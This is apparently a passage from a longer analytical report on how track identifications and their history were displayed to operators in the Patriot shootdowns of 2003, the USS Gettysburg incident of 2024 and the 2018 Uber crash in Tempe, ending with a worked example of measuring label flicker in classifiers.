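The paper does not report how often teams misidentified an aircraft or fired on the wrong one, which is a bigger problem for the claim about hidden identifications. Naming the tracks that deserve attention is a different skill from working out what they are. After a simulation, officers rated the evidence panel highly as a way to avoid attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft, but this was only their opinion. Morrison and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the resources to measure the effect of each part separately. The gains may therefore have come from the path of the track, the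 ranked list or a clearer layout of numbers, and the evidence panel may have contributed little.

### Too little time to read

In a 1990 article in the US Naval Institute's *Proceedings*, W. P. Gruner argued that the officers on the Vincennes could not have decided better because they had no time to confirm or reject uncertain information. A panel with three lists of evidence for each reading gives officers under that time pressure more text to get through.

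Hutchins and colleagues reply that the display would save officers time by making comparisons they had made in their heads and by replacing numbers with pictures. In the evaluation, teams asked for routine data less often and spotted critical tracks sooner, which gives this claim some support. In one case, a captain heard his tactical action officer order a warning, glanced at the track's path and saw the reason without asking.

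This reply works better for the track profile than for the evidence panel. Officers said the panel helped substantially with conflicting data when they had time, which supports much of Gruner's point. A format that is quicker to read might narrow the gap. Rummel (1995), in *Subjective Evaluation of Human-Computer Interface Options for a Tactical Decision Support System*, had already recommended a full list of evidence that avoided letters and numbers. Liebhaber and Feher later proposed a bar beside each item, pointing left if the item raised the threat rating and right if it lowered it, with longer bars for stronger effects. They had not yet run a usability study of this design.

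### From prototype to fleet

None of these papers reports that the Navy installed the display on its ships. The display's designers, Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, wrote in *Implications of Decision Making Research for Decision Support and Displays* (1998) that significant work remained on how to design such systems and train people to use them.

Liebhaber and Feher's 2002 account suggests that at least the priority list had not become standard equipment. Air-defence teams still kept lists of important contacts by hand, on a status board or paper. A typical combat information centre had more than 20 consoles with up to eight different interface formats, and people copied critical data onto whiteboards and notepads.

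Officers who reviewed the newer design asked to see how a track's threat rating had changed and which track numbers the aircraft had carried before, neither of which the prototype had shown. The rating history would show earlier judgments about the danger, though not necessarily earlier labels. The list of previous numbers would help when one aircraft receives more than one, as Flight 655 did. Liebhaber and Feher added both histories to their proposed window but left studying their effects to future research.

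## Patriot in 2003 and USS Gettysburg in 2024: friendly aircraft labelled as missiles

Patriot is a US Army system that fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and other missiles. Its software assigns the labels, whereas on the Vincennes an operator typed in the wrong one. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets within eleven days, killing three aircrew. The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado, which the software had labelled an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. The second was a US Navy F/A-18, shot down after the system reported an incoming ballistic missile.

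In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy Super Hornet over the Red Sea after the ship's crew mistook the jet for a cruise missile. Both aviators ejected and survived.

These cases involve two different faults. A label may rest on a single source, so nothing contradicts it when that source is wrong. A source may also fail without the screen clearly showing it, so operators treat the lack of data as information about the aircraft. Public accounts of the three US F-15E fighters lost over Kuwait in March 2026 do not describe what the displays showed, so they can't yet add to the comparison.

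### How Patriot labels a track

A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a control station for the crew. Its computer labels a track from its flight profile (how it moves) and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF Board of Inquiry's findings.

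The crew can run Patriot in two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a US system of the 1970s for shooting down ballistic missiles in a nuclear war. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, argues that Safeguard's logic suited the edge of space but not the lower atmosphere, where a computer has many more chances to mislabel something.

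*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces a ten-level scale of automation by the researcher Thomas Sheridan. At level 5, which roughly matches Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At level 6, which roughly matches automatic mode, the computer carries out its suggestion unless the operator vetoes it within a limited time. If the operator is still checking a label when time runs out, Patriot fires in automatic mode but not in semi-automatic mode.

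The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, explains that Patriot's job in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles, but that batteries could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. Patriot had no general air-defence role. A Patriot battery shot down the Tornado under the self-defence rule.

### The Tornado

At 23:48 GMT on 22 March 2003, Tornado ZG710, the second of a pair returning from Iraq, had just begun its descent to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A nearby Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on the radar display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The crew had about a minute to decide. The system queried the track by IFF and got no reply, and the crew fired. The missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet and killed the pilot and the navigator instantly.

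The computer had applied its rules correctly. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. The Tornado met them as it began its descent. The RAF Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

The Board also concluded that the computer would probably have relabelled the track if the crew had waited, because the Tornado's flight path was changing, so the label described a short stretch of the flight. The Ministry of Defence does not say how long the battery had been tracking the jet or what label it had before the descent. If the software had first labelled it an aircraft, a classification history would have given the crew reason to doubt the missile label, because an anti-radiation missile launched from an aircraft should appear as a second track, not as a new label on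 the aircraft's own track. If the battery had only just picked up the Tornado, there was no earlier label to show.

### One silence, counted twice

According to published accounts, the crew could see the missile symbol and the unanswered IFF query. The accounts do not describe any display of which criteria the track had met. Hawley writes that the Army has since taught trainees how to query the system to confirm or reject its label, so operators can apparently retrieve some of the evidence. He does not explain what the system returns, or whether crews could have done the same in 2003.

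The computer had already used the lack of a reply when it chose the symbol. Without the criteria, a crew could easily treat the symbol and the missing reply as two separate reasons to fire, and so overestimate the evidence. The only other evidence was one radar's measurement of a descending flight path.

The Tornado failed to respond because of a fault on board. Groundcrew had tested its Mode 4 IFF, the encrypted military mode, before engine start and found it working, and an RAF missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had logged no fault. But the Board found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any query during the mission. It thought a power supply failure was the most likely cause, and learned that the cockpit might not display some failures of this kind. The navigator had checked the IFF switches at the right times, but their positions didn't show whether the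 equipment had power.

The Patriot crew's equipment could not have detected this silent failure. Their Mode 4 interrogator was working throughout, so a health light on it would have stayed green, and it would get no valid reply from either a dead transponder or an enemy missile. The failure was detectable in the aircraft. The RAF's senior reviewer recommended a cockpit warning for every way the IFF could fail, plus a check after take-off in which a control authority queries each aircraft and confirms its reply. Procedures for flying with a broken IFF already existed, but the Tornado's crew could not use them without knowing it was broken.

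The battery also lacked sources that might have contradicted the label:

- All coalition aircraft used Mode 1, an unencrypted IFF mode, but nobody had loaded its codes into the battery's equipment. The Board counted this as a contributory factor, though Mode 1 would have helped only if the Tornado's fault had left it working.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no access to the wider picture of the airspace.

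The Board thought that a crew with information from other units would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. Another unit might have followed it from Iraq or known that a pair of jets was due back.

A display of the label's source and age would have helped less than a second source, which would have given the crew a reason to doubt the label. The display could have shown that the missile label came from one radar, was based partly on the missing reply, and was only seconds old. That might have persuaded a cautious crew to wait, but this crew already knew it was working alone, and the Army had trained it to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

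The official explanations differ on how much Patriot was to blame for the misidentification. In *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributes it to the failed transponder. The RAF Board listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot's criteria, rules, training, isolation and IFF procedures. The Board's explanation is better, because transponder failures are ordinary and an identification system should tolerate them.

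### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The significance of a missing reply also depended on the mix of friendly aircraft and enemy missiles in the sky. The Defense Science Board counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas during the 30 days of the war, compared with 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. It also reported that Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises.

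If one friendly flight in a hundred had failed to answer a query, a rate invented for illustration, there would have been 410 silent friendly flights, about 45 for every ballistic missile. Nearly all the evidence for telling the two apart would then have had to come from the flight path, and criteria as broad as those for anti-radiation missiles could not have provided it.

Patriot could seem reliable and still be dangerous. Two friendly aircraft were lost in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000. But *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), also by Hawley, counts eleven engagements by US Patriot units, two of which destroyed friendly jets. A crew that saw a missile label thousands of times less often than a friendly aircraft had little chance to learn how often the label was wrong.

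### The F/A-18 and the missile that may not have existed

After the Tornado's loss, some commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired. Their units kept the system in automatic mode with the launchers on standby, so it could select a target but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April 2003 Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18C back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. In Hawley's account, Patriot reported a ballistic missile, but the track was false and came from electromagnetic interference with the radar. At battalion headquarters the tactical director, the officer in charge of the engagement, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired a PAC-3, a missile that switches on its own seeker as it nears the target. The seeker found White's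 jet instead of a ballistic missile, and the PAC-3 destroyed the jet, killing him.

Other accounts say that Patriot misidentified the jet itself. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, Central Command's summary stated that two Patriot batteries had misidentified the jet as an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. The summary did not explain the misidentification. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that Central Command took more than 20 months to release the summary. Six years before he described a false track, Hawley also wrote in Armed Forces Journal that Patriot had misclassified the F/A-18.

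The difference matters for display design. If the computer mislabelled the jet, it gave a real object the wrong type, as happened with the Tornado. If the track was false, there was no object to label, and the track became linked to the jet only when the missile's seeker picked a target. Hawley's later account is easier to believe because a jet flying home to its carrier moves very little like a ballistic missile, but he gives no radar data to support it.

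If the track was false, a screen could have helped most by showing which radars had detected the supposed missile and whether any other kind of sensor had. Even that could mislead, because reports from two batteries would seem to confirm each other but would not be independent evidence if the same interference had reached both radars.

Information about the track would not have revealed the mistake that released the missile either. Hawley thinks the tactical director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. The director needed to see what his order would do. The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which keeps the launchers ready but requires an operator to consent to each engagement. This setting moves Patriot from level 6 back to level 5 on Sheridan's scale, and it works whether a label is wrong because of a broad rule, a false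 track or an unforeseen cause.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it believed he had enough evidence after the launch to abort the missile. Hawley considered this hindsight. He argued that the crews had done what the Army trained them to do and probably never knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18.

### Would the crews have read more?

The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's displays, software and largely automatic operating procedure were poorly suited to the 2003 war. It wanted changes to software, displays and training that would give operators more control.

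Hawley, of the Army Research Laboratory, writes in Armed Forces Journal that Patriot's problems had more to do with how the Army organised air battle management than with the design of individual pieces of equipment. The general who commissioned his team's assessment worried that crews had not taken in what their displays already showed. If the general was right, crews might also have missed an extra line giving the source of a label.

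Training had encouraged this. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers controlling Patriot had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had weakened. The briefing also called for direct communication between air-defence controllers and aircraft. The Army board criticised the training for drilling procedures by rote.

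The Army changed its training after the war, and Hawley thinks the most important reform may have been its acceptance that the system can be wrong. He adds that similar incidents still occurred in later operational tests, especially when events departed from the script. Teaching operators to question a label helps only if they also have the time and experience to judge whether it is correct. The training and display reforms depend on each other, since an operator who questions a missile label needs a display that shows the reason for it.

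### USS Gettysburg: sources that failed unnoticed

Gettysburg had far more sources of information than an isolated Patriot battery. The cruiser ran air defence for the strike group of the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. It could use its own radar, IFF, voice radio and Link 16, a data link through which ships and aircraft share tracks and identities. Another network, the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), combines radar measurements from several ships and aircraft into a shared picture.

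The Navy released its 152-page investigation in December 2025 with names and many conclusions blacked out. Air Force Times gives the fullest sequence of events. It reports the time of the shootdown in Zulu time (GMT). The table lists the article's other times as GMT too, which is an assumption. It was already 22 December in the Red Sea when the shootdown happened.

| Time (GMT), 21 December 2024 | Event |
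|---|---|
| About 17:00 | The strike group launches attacks on the Houthis, the armed movement in Yemen that had been firing at ships. |
| About 18:00 to just after 21:00 | Link 16 is down. |
| Later that evening | The Houthis respond sooner than expected. Commanders reassign some strike jets to defend the group against drones and missiles. |
| 23:25 | Gettysburg fires at a Super Hornet returning to the carrier. The strike group's lawyer sees "blue tracks" where others had identified an enemy cruise missile. Someone calls on a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." |
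| By 23:26 | Gettysburg has fired at a second Super Hornet. |
| Until almost 23:30 | The battle watch captain gives no order to hold or cease fire. |

The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target and fell into the sea. Gettysburg had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* quotes a US official as saying that the group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, and had reports of more drones in the air. Gettysburg's watch also believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed, so anything still flying toward the ships looked like part of the attack.

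Both Super Hornets were tagged "unknown" before the crew treated them as cruise missiles. Public accounts do not establish who or what changed the identification, so it is unclear whether Aegis's software produced a wrong label, as Patriot's did. The accounts do explain why nothing on the screen marked the jets as friendly.

TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes what several members of the crew told investigators about the IFF equipment. It failed often, and in different ways:

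- The display showed "stale IFF video", apparently old replies that stayed on the screen.
- The display did not show replies in Mode 5, the encrypted mode that succeeded Mode 4.
- IFF replies did not match tracks in the CEC picture.

Link 16 had also worsened noticeably over the preceding weeks, with repeated outages. That night, Gettysburg had reduced its main radar's coverage until shortly before the shots so that a helicopter could land, and the E-2D radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its own radar. The ship may therefore have had little track history that could show, for example, that an aircraft had come from a tanker or a patrol station.

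The people on watch did not know that the IFF system was failing. According to The Washington Times (2025), they had taken over at a shift change while the jets were returning. Investigators quoted by Air Force Times described the watch team's "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

### What "unknown" left out

The tag "unknown" covered two situations. In one, working equipment queries an aircraft and gets no answer, which is weak evidence that the aircraft isn't a friend. In the other, the equipment cannot receive, display or match the answer, which is no evidence about the aircraft. Operators who thought the IFF was working would naturally mistake the second situation for the first.

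A display of source and age could have helped more on the Gettysburg than with the Tornado, because much of the failure was in the ship's own equipment. But each IFF fault would need a different mark. Stale replies need an age beside them, so that an operator can see that the last one arrived, for example, six minutes ago. If Mode 5 replies fail to appear, an age counter on each track may stay blank and look normal. A count of replies for the whole ship would work better, since a count of zero with many friendly jets in the air should set off an alarm. Replies that match no track need to stay visible near the tracks they might belong to. The Vincennes crew had the reverse problem when they attached a military reply to an airliner that had not sent it.

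Such a mark, for example "unknown, IFF unreliable", would also have stayed on the screen after the shift change and alerted the next watch to the faults. Some of the previous crew knew about the faults, but the screens apparently did not show them.

It might not have saved the jet. The faults had come and gone for weeks, so a warning light would have been on much of the time, and people stop noticing lights like that. The software can also warn only about failures it detects, and a program that draws an old reply as current may not record the reply's age. The crew also missed evidence other than IFF. The Washington Times reports that "multiple data points" should have marked the jets as friendly, and TWZ reports that the crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

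The most striking piece of that other evidence is the blue tracks that the strike group's lawyer saw. Someone else's screen showed an aircraft as friendly while Gettysburg was treating it as a missile. As with the Vincennes and the frigate Sides, two crews in one group identified the same object differently. A mark on the ship's screen showing that another unit considered the track friendly would have been more useful than any information about the health of Gettysburg's own IFF, because it would have directly contradicted the missile identification.

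The strength of this argument depends on when the tracks turned blue, which published accounts do not establish. The lawyer noticed them at 23:25, the minute in which Gettysburg began firing. A shared display could have stopped the first shot if the tracks had turned blue several minutes earlier, but if they turned blue only then, it could at best have prevented the second. The accounts do show that seeing the right colour wasn't enough, because almost five minutes passed without an order to stop.

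### What the Navy blamed and what it paid to fix

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the misidentification to too little integrated training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group. Forceful backup means that crew members speak up when a superior is about to make a mistake. The public statement contains little about equipment and does not mention IFF or Link 16.

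Good evidence supports that emphasis. Investigators found that Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown and had taken no part in planning that day's attack. Its captain, Justin Hodges, told them the decision to reassign strike jets to air defence had surprised him. A crew that knew the carrier's flight plans and habits would have had a better chance of recognising a jet on its way to land.

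At a press briefing on the day of the release, however, a Navy officer quoted by TWZ said the problem of making IFF work with other systems "was not just a cruiser issue" and affected ships across the fleet. Another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown on correcting deficiencies in the Aegis combat system. The Navy also began 15 training initiatives.

The equipment faults help explain why the jets were unknown, and the failures of training and procedure explain why the crew fired at unknown aircraft close to its own carrier. These explanations are compatible, but they conflict over responsibility. The investigators judged Hodges's decision wrong given all the information available to him, and held that he could have understood and reduced the problems with both his equipment and his crew. That judgment is fair regarding the long record of IFF faults, which somebody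 on the ship knew about, but less fair to the watch that had just taken over, whose members could not allow for a failure that was not clear from their screens or from what their colleagues had told them.

A crew trained to ask whether IFF is working still needs a way to find out. In TWZ's account of the briefing, the officers did not say whether the corrected software warns operators when identification data is old or missing.

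## The Uber crash in Tempe, 2018: each new label erased the object's history

In the naval and Patriot cases, people acted on an identification without seeing how it had come about, whereas in Tempe, Arizona, a program lacked that history. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked a bicycle across a wide road. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It then changed her label repeatedly, and at each change it stopped using the record of where she had been.

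The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the sequence from the car's data. Its *Vehicle Automation Report* explains the software, and its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the final findings on the cause.

### The labels and the predicted paths

The car was a Volvo XC90 with eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar, a roof-mounted sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The software combined data from all three kinds of sensor to label each object "vehicle", "pedestrian", "bicycle" or "other", which meant unknown. It gave some sensors priority over others, and recent observations priority over older ones.

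The car was heading north at about 44 mph (20 metres per second) in the right-hand of two through lanes. Herzberg was walking from the median, on the car's left, towards the right. In the table, "static" means the software predicted that she would stay where she was, and "left lane" means the through lane to the left of the car's lane.

| Seconds before impact | Sensor | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
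| 5.6 | Radar | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Lidar | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Lidar | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Lidar | Vehicle | Along the left lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Lidar | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Lidar | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Lidar | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Lidar | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
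| 1.2 | Lidar | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully on its path |
| 0 | | | Impact at 39 mph |

The system never labelled her a pedestrian, and the published explanations don't quite agree. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* states that the software could recognise pedestrians only near a crosswalk. One passage of the NTSB's final report also attributes the missing label to the lack of a crosswalk. Elsewhere, however, the NTSB writes that the software could identify pedestrians but would not assume that they meant to cross outside a crosswalk. If so, the lack of a crosswalk better explains why the system predicted her path wrongly than why it mislabelled her.

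The investigators also don't explain why the lidar's label kept changing. Their timeline lists one sensor at each step, so readers can't tell whether the radar or cameras would have supported a different label.

### What a new label did to the forecast

The software predicted an object's path from the object's goal and tracking history. The goal was whatever an object with that label usually does, so the software normally expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along it. The tracking history was the series of positions where the system had already detected the object.

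When the label changed, the software no longer considered the earlier positions. It made a new forecast from the current position and the new label, with results that depended on the label:

- "Other" had no goal. The software treated the object as static and did not count it as a possible obstacle unless it was directly on the car's path.
- "Vehicle" and "bicycle" usually had the goal of following the lane. Twice the first forecast after a change to one of these labels was static, and the lane forecast appeared a fraction of a second later.
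- "Pedestrian" had no set goal away from a crosswalk, but the software could predict a crossing from the person's observed velocity if it kept detecting a pedestrian.

Herzberg therefore appeared to be either standing in another lane or travelling along it, parallel to the car, and in neither case would she cross the car's path. The software needed at least two positions to detect her sideways movement, but each new label erased her earlier positions and left only the current one.

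The same loss occurred when the lidar first detected her. The radar had estimated her speed 0.4 seconds earlier, but the software treated the lidar's detection as a new object with no history or known velocity. The radar's estimate might not have shown that she was crossing, because radar best measures motion toward or away from itself, and she was walking almost at right angles to that line.

### What her positions would have predicted

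The distances in the final report give a rough estimate of her walking speed. At 5.6 seconds before impact, she was about 3 metres from the median kerb. At 3.9 seconds, she had just entered the left through lane, which began about 6 metres from the kerb. (That figure is the road's width of 15.5 metres minus two lanes of 4.1 metres and a bicycle lane of 1.2 metres.) She had covered about 3 metres in 1.7 seconds, or about 1.8 metres per second, which is a brisk walk.

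Suppose a program had ignored the label and extended that line at the same speed. It would have predicted at 3.9 seconds that she would:

- reach the edge of the car's lane, some 10 metres from the kerb, about 2.4 seconds later;
- be about 13 metres from the kerb when the car arrived, well inside its lane.

The first prediction matches the car's data, in which she was partly in the car's lane at 1.5 seconds. The second matches the collision.

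The car also had enough room to stop with ordinary braking. It was 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact, and stopping from 20 metres per second in that distance takes a steady deceleration of about 2.7 metres per second squared. Uber's software classed braking as an emergency only above 7 metres per second squared, or if the braking force had to build up very quickly.

The static forecast caused another error 1.5 seconds before impact. The software planned to steer around the object on its right, the side Herzberg was walking toward. Within 0.3 seconds that plan no longer worked. The label then changed back to "bicycle", and the software finally detected an imminent collision. The new label was still wrong, but Herzberg was now in the car's lane, so even a bicycle following that lane would have been in the way.

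Her positions were useful throughout, although every label was wrong. This is a good reason to store positions and labels separately, with one list of positions and times and another of labels, times and sensors. A new label then adds an entry to the second list without changing the first. The forecast can still take the label into account, since bicycles and pedestrians move differently, while keeping the record of the object's earlier movement.

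But keeping the positions might not have been enough. The label stayed "bicycle" from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, and at her estimated speed she moved almost 2 metres sideways in that time, nearly half the width of the lane. Even with this history, the software still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. It apparently gave more weight to the goal it attached to "bicycle" than to her movement. Methods that keep a label stable would therefore have helped only if they had settled on "pedestrian".

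Discarding history when a label changes can also be reasonable, because the change may mean that the track has switched to another object. If a person steps out from behind a parked van and the software attaches her to the van's track, the van's five minutes of standing still are a poor basis for predicting her movement. The NTSB does not say whether Uber discarded history for this reason. A sudden jump in position or speed is better evidence of a switch than a new label, and the published positions from the Tempe crash are consistent with one person walking steadily. But a person right beside the van may cause no visible jump, so the software could keep the old positions and give them less weight when there may have been a switch.

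### What the operator could see

A tablet in the middle of the dashboard showed the route and the car's progress along it. The operator could tap it to tag events for later review, such as a stopped school bus or an odd manoeuvre by the car. The investigators don't mention any display of detected objects, their labels or their predicted paths, so the tablet apparently didn't show her when these changed.

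According to the NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, the operator was also responsible for monitoring diagnostic messages on that screen. None appeared, because the system had detected no fault in itself. The software had repeatedly changed its label for one object, but it was not designed to report that as a problem. The first warning was a sound 0.2 seconds before impact. The final report states that the system gave no alert a second earlier, when it began to suppress braking, although IEEE Spectrum's account says it did.

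The operator told investigators that she had been watching the tablet. The tablet's data show that she had not touched it for 19 minutes and that it had displayed nothing requiring her input. Streaming records show that a television programme was playing on her phone's account throughout the trip. In the video from inside the car, she looks down toward the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone, 23 times in the last three minutes. The last glance began 6 seconds before impact and lasted about 5 seconds.

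Showing the labels on the tablet would probably not have saved Herzberg. The labels kept changing for about four seconds, and to read them an operator would have had to look away from the road, where Herzberg was visible through the windscreen. Four nights later, a police officer driving the same car toward the spot at 5 mph could see a stand-in with a bicycle from 194 metres away. Lina Karam, a computer engineering professor at Arizona State University, told the radio station KJZZ (2018) that Uber relied on an attentive operator but also required her to monitor data, which took her attention off the road.

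A sound might have worked better than a list if it had made the operator look up when the software kept relabelling something near the car's path. But operators would soon have ignored an alarm that went off often, and the investigators don't report how often the software relabelled objects on uneventful trips.

### How much of the crash the labels explain

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop monitoring a system that seldom fails. The board also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired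 by drugs.

Marc Green, a human-factors consultant, finds this ranking inexplicable in *Death By Uber 4*. He argues that 72 routine trips around the same route made a loss of vigilance inevitable, so Uber should not rank below the operator. The board's own research review partly supports him, since it concluded that people are very poor at watching automation for failures. But streaming a programme while responsible for a moving car is more than a gradual loss of attention, and Uber's policy forbade it.

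Uber had also removed safeguards that might have caught the lapse. In autumn 2017 it cut the number of operators per car from two to one, and supervisors rarely checked the videos from inside the cars. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* adds that the self-driving group had no formal safety plan and no separate operational safety division.

The braking rules applied once the software detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact. To avoid reacting violently to false alarms, the system suppressed braking for one second while it rechecked the hazard or the operator took over. After that second, it would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually.

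This rule delayed the car's response, but by then Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly the car could brake left little to gain from responding sooner. A rough calculation suggests that braking at once within those limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35. The failure to brake earlier mattered more, because gentle braking could then have stopped the car.

Volvo's own emergency braking had no such restrictions, but Uber had switched it off during automated driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise between their commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its system began braking 1.4 seconds before the original impact and avoided her in 17 variations, because the slowing car gave her time to get clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed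 that the sensors worked perfectly, which makes the results look better for Volvo. However, in a separate British track test with a dummy and a bicycle, the standard car also avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

An attentive driver or a working emergency brake could have prevented the death even if the software had kept discarding the object's history. The relabelling explains why the automated system did not react while it still had several seconds, but this does not establish that the relabelling caused the crash.

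### Uber's changes and the rerun

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed in December 2018 with different software. The new version keeps an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and it can predict that a pedestrian will cross outside a crosswalk. It no longer suppresses braking in an emergency, and it brakes even when braking can only make a collision less severe. Uber also kept Volvo's emergency braking active, put a second person back in each car and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. Its internal audit recommended checking the operator's display against industry guidelines, but the published recommendation does not mention showing labels or their history.

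When investigators asked what difference the software changes would have made, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a version from September 2018. It reported that the new software labelled Herzberg a pedestrian at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. The software also predicted that she would cross into the car's path and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact, which would have prevented the crash.

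These are Uber's own results, and they don't show how much the retained positions contributed. The new software classified the pedestrian correctly early on and could allow for her crossing the road, which might have been enough to predict her path even without those positions. A better test of the history rule would have kept the original sequence of wrong labels and changed only what the software did with her earlier positions. Uber had also revised the software after studying this crash, so success on the same data is weak evidence of how it would handle other crossings. Its first tests back on public roads could not resolve these questions either, because Uber limited them to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph.

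## From frame-by-frame labels to one label per track: a worked example

When a tracked object's label keeps changing, as Elaine Herzberg's did in Tempe, software can compute one label for the track from the single-frame labels. The usual methods are simple enough to work through by hand.

Suppose the small object approaching the warship is a drone, and a camera classifier labels it in ten successive frames as drone, drone, bird, drone, bird, drone, drone, drone, bird, drone. Suppose the classifier is right in 70 percent of frames, for drones and birds alike. These numbers are invented, but real classifiers can do worse on difficult video. In *Multi-Object Tracking Consistently Improves Wildlife Inference*, Muthivhi, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier on three sets of animal videos. It was right in 77, 45 and 22 percent of frames, though it had more than two types to choose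 from.

### Why labels flicker

A single-image classifier labels each frame separately, so a small change in the picture can change the label. Labels for distant objects are especially likely to change. *BirdRecorder's AI on Sky* (Klar, Gifary and colleagues, 2025) describes a German camera system that stops wind turbines when a red kite, a protected bird of prey, flies too close. A kite fills only a few pixels at 800 metres, compared with more than a hundred at 300 metres.

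The viewing angle also affects the label. BirdRecorder's classifier labelled one red kite a buzzard while the bird's pose hid its forked tail and the curve of its wings. The label changed to "kite" 300 milliseconds later, when both were visible. Blur, poor light and cluttered backgrounds have similar effects. In the videos that Muthivhi and colleagues used, the classifier briefly labelled a rabbit at night as a swan and as a cat, and its label for a deer switched between horse, roe deer, fallow deer and red deer.

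Thresholds make small changes look large. A classifier normally produces a score for each type, and the software turns the scores into a label. If the threshold is 0.50 and an object's drone score falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the label changes even though the picture has hardly changed.

A threshold can also make a visible object disappear from the output. *Albireo* (2026), which describes video software for small computers, uses the term "detector flicker" for when a visible object's score drops below the threshold for a frame. The software may then delete the object and start it again as a tentative one. If tentative objects need several detections before they appear in the output, one missed frame causes a gap of several frames.

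### How to measure flicker

The flip rate is the number of label changes divided by the number of pairs of consecutive frames. The example object has ten frames, which make nine pairs. Its label changes six times, so its flip rate is 6/9, or 0.67.

The formula resembles the fragment error that Zhang and Wang defined in *On The Stability of Video Detection and Tracking* (2016). They counted how often a detector lost or regained an object, divided by the track's length minus one, and averaged the result over all tracks. They also measured how much the box around the object jitters, with one measure for position and one for size or shape. They had to match the detector's boxes to tracks marked by hand. *Integrated Object Detection and Tracking with Tracklet-Conditioned Detection* (2018) extended the measures to tracks built by software.

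A flip rate does not show how long each interruption lasts. *Following the Flow* (2026), on detecting small objects, measures the average length of unbroken runs of detections and the longest gap between them. If "bird" counts as a gap, the example object's drone runs last two, one, three and one frames, an average of 1.75, and its longest gap is one frame. *Unified Video Dense Prediction from Disjoint Data* (2026) applies a stricter test to pixel labels, which must stay the same through a whole window of frames. Of the eight three-frame windows in the example, only the one covering frames six to eight passes.

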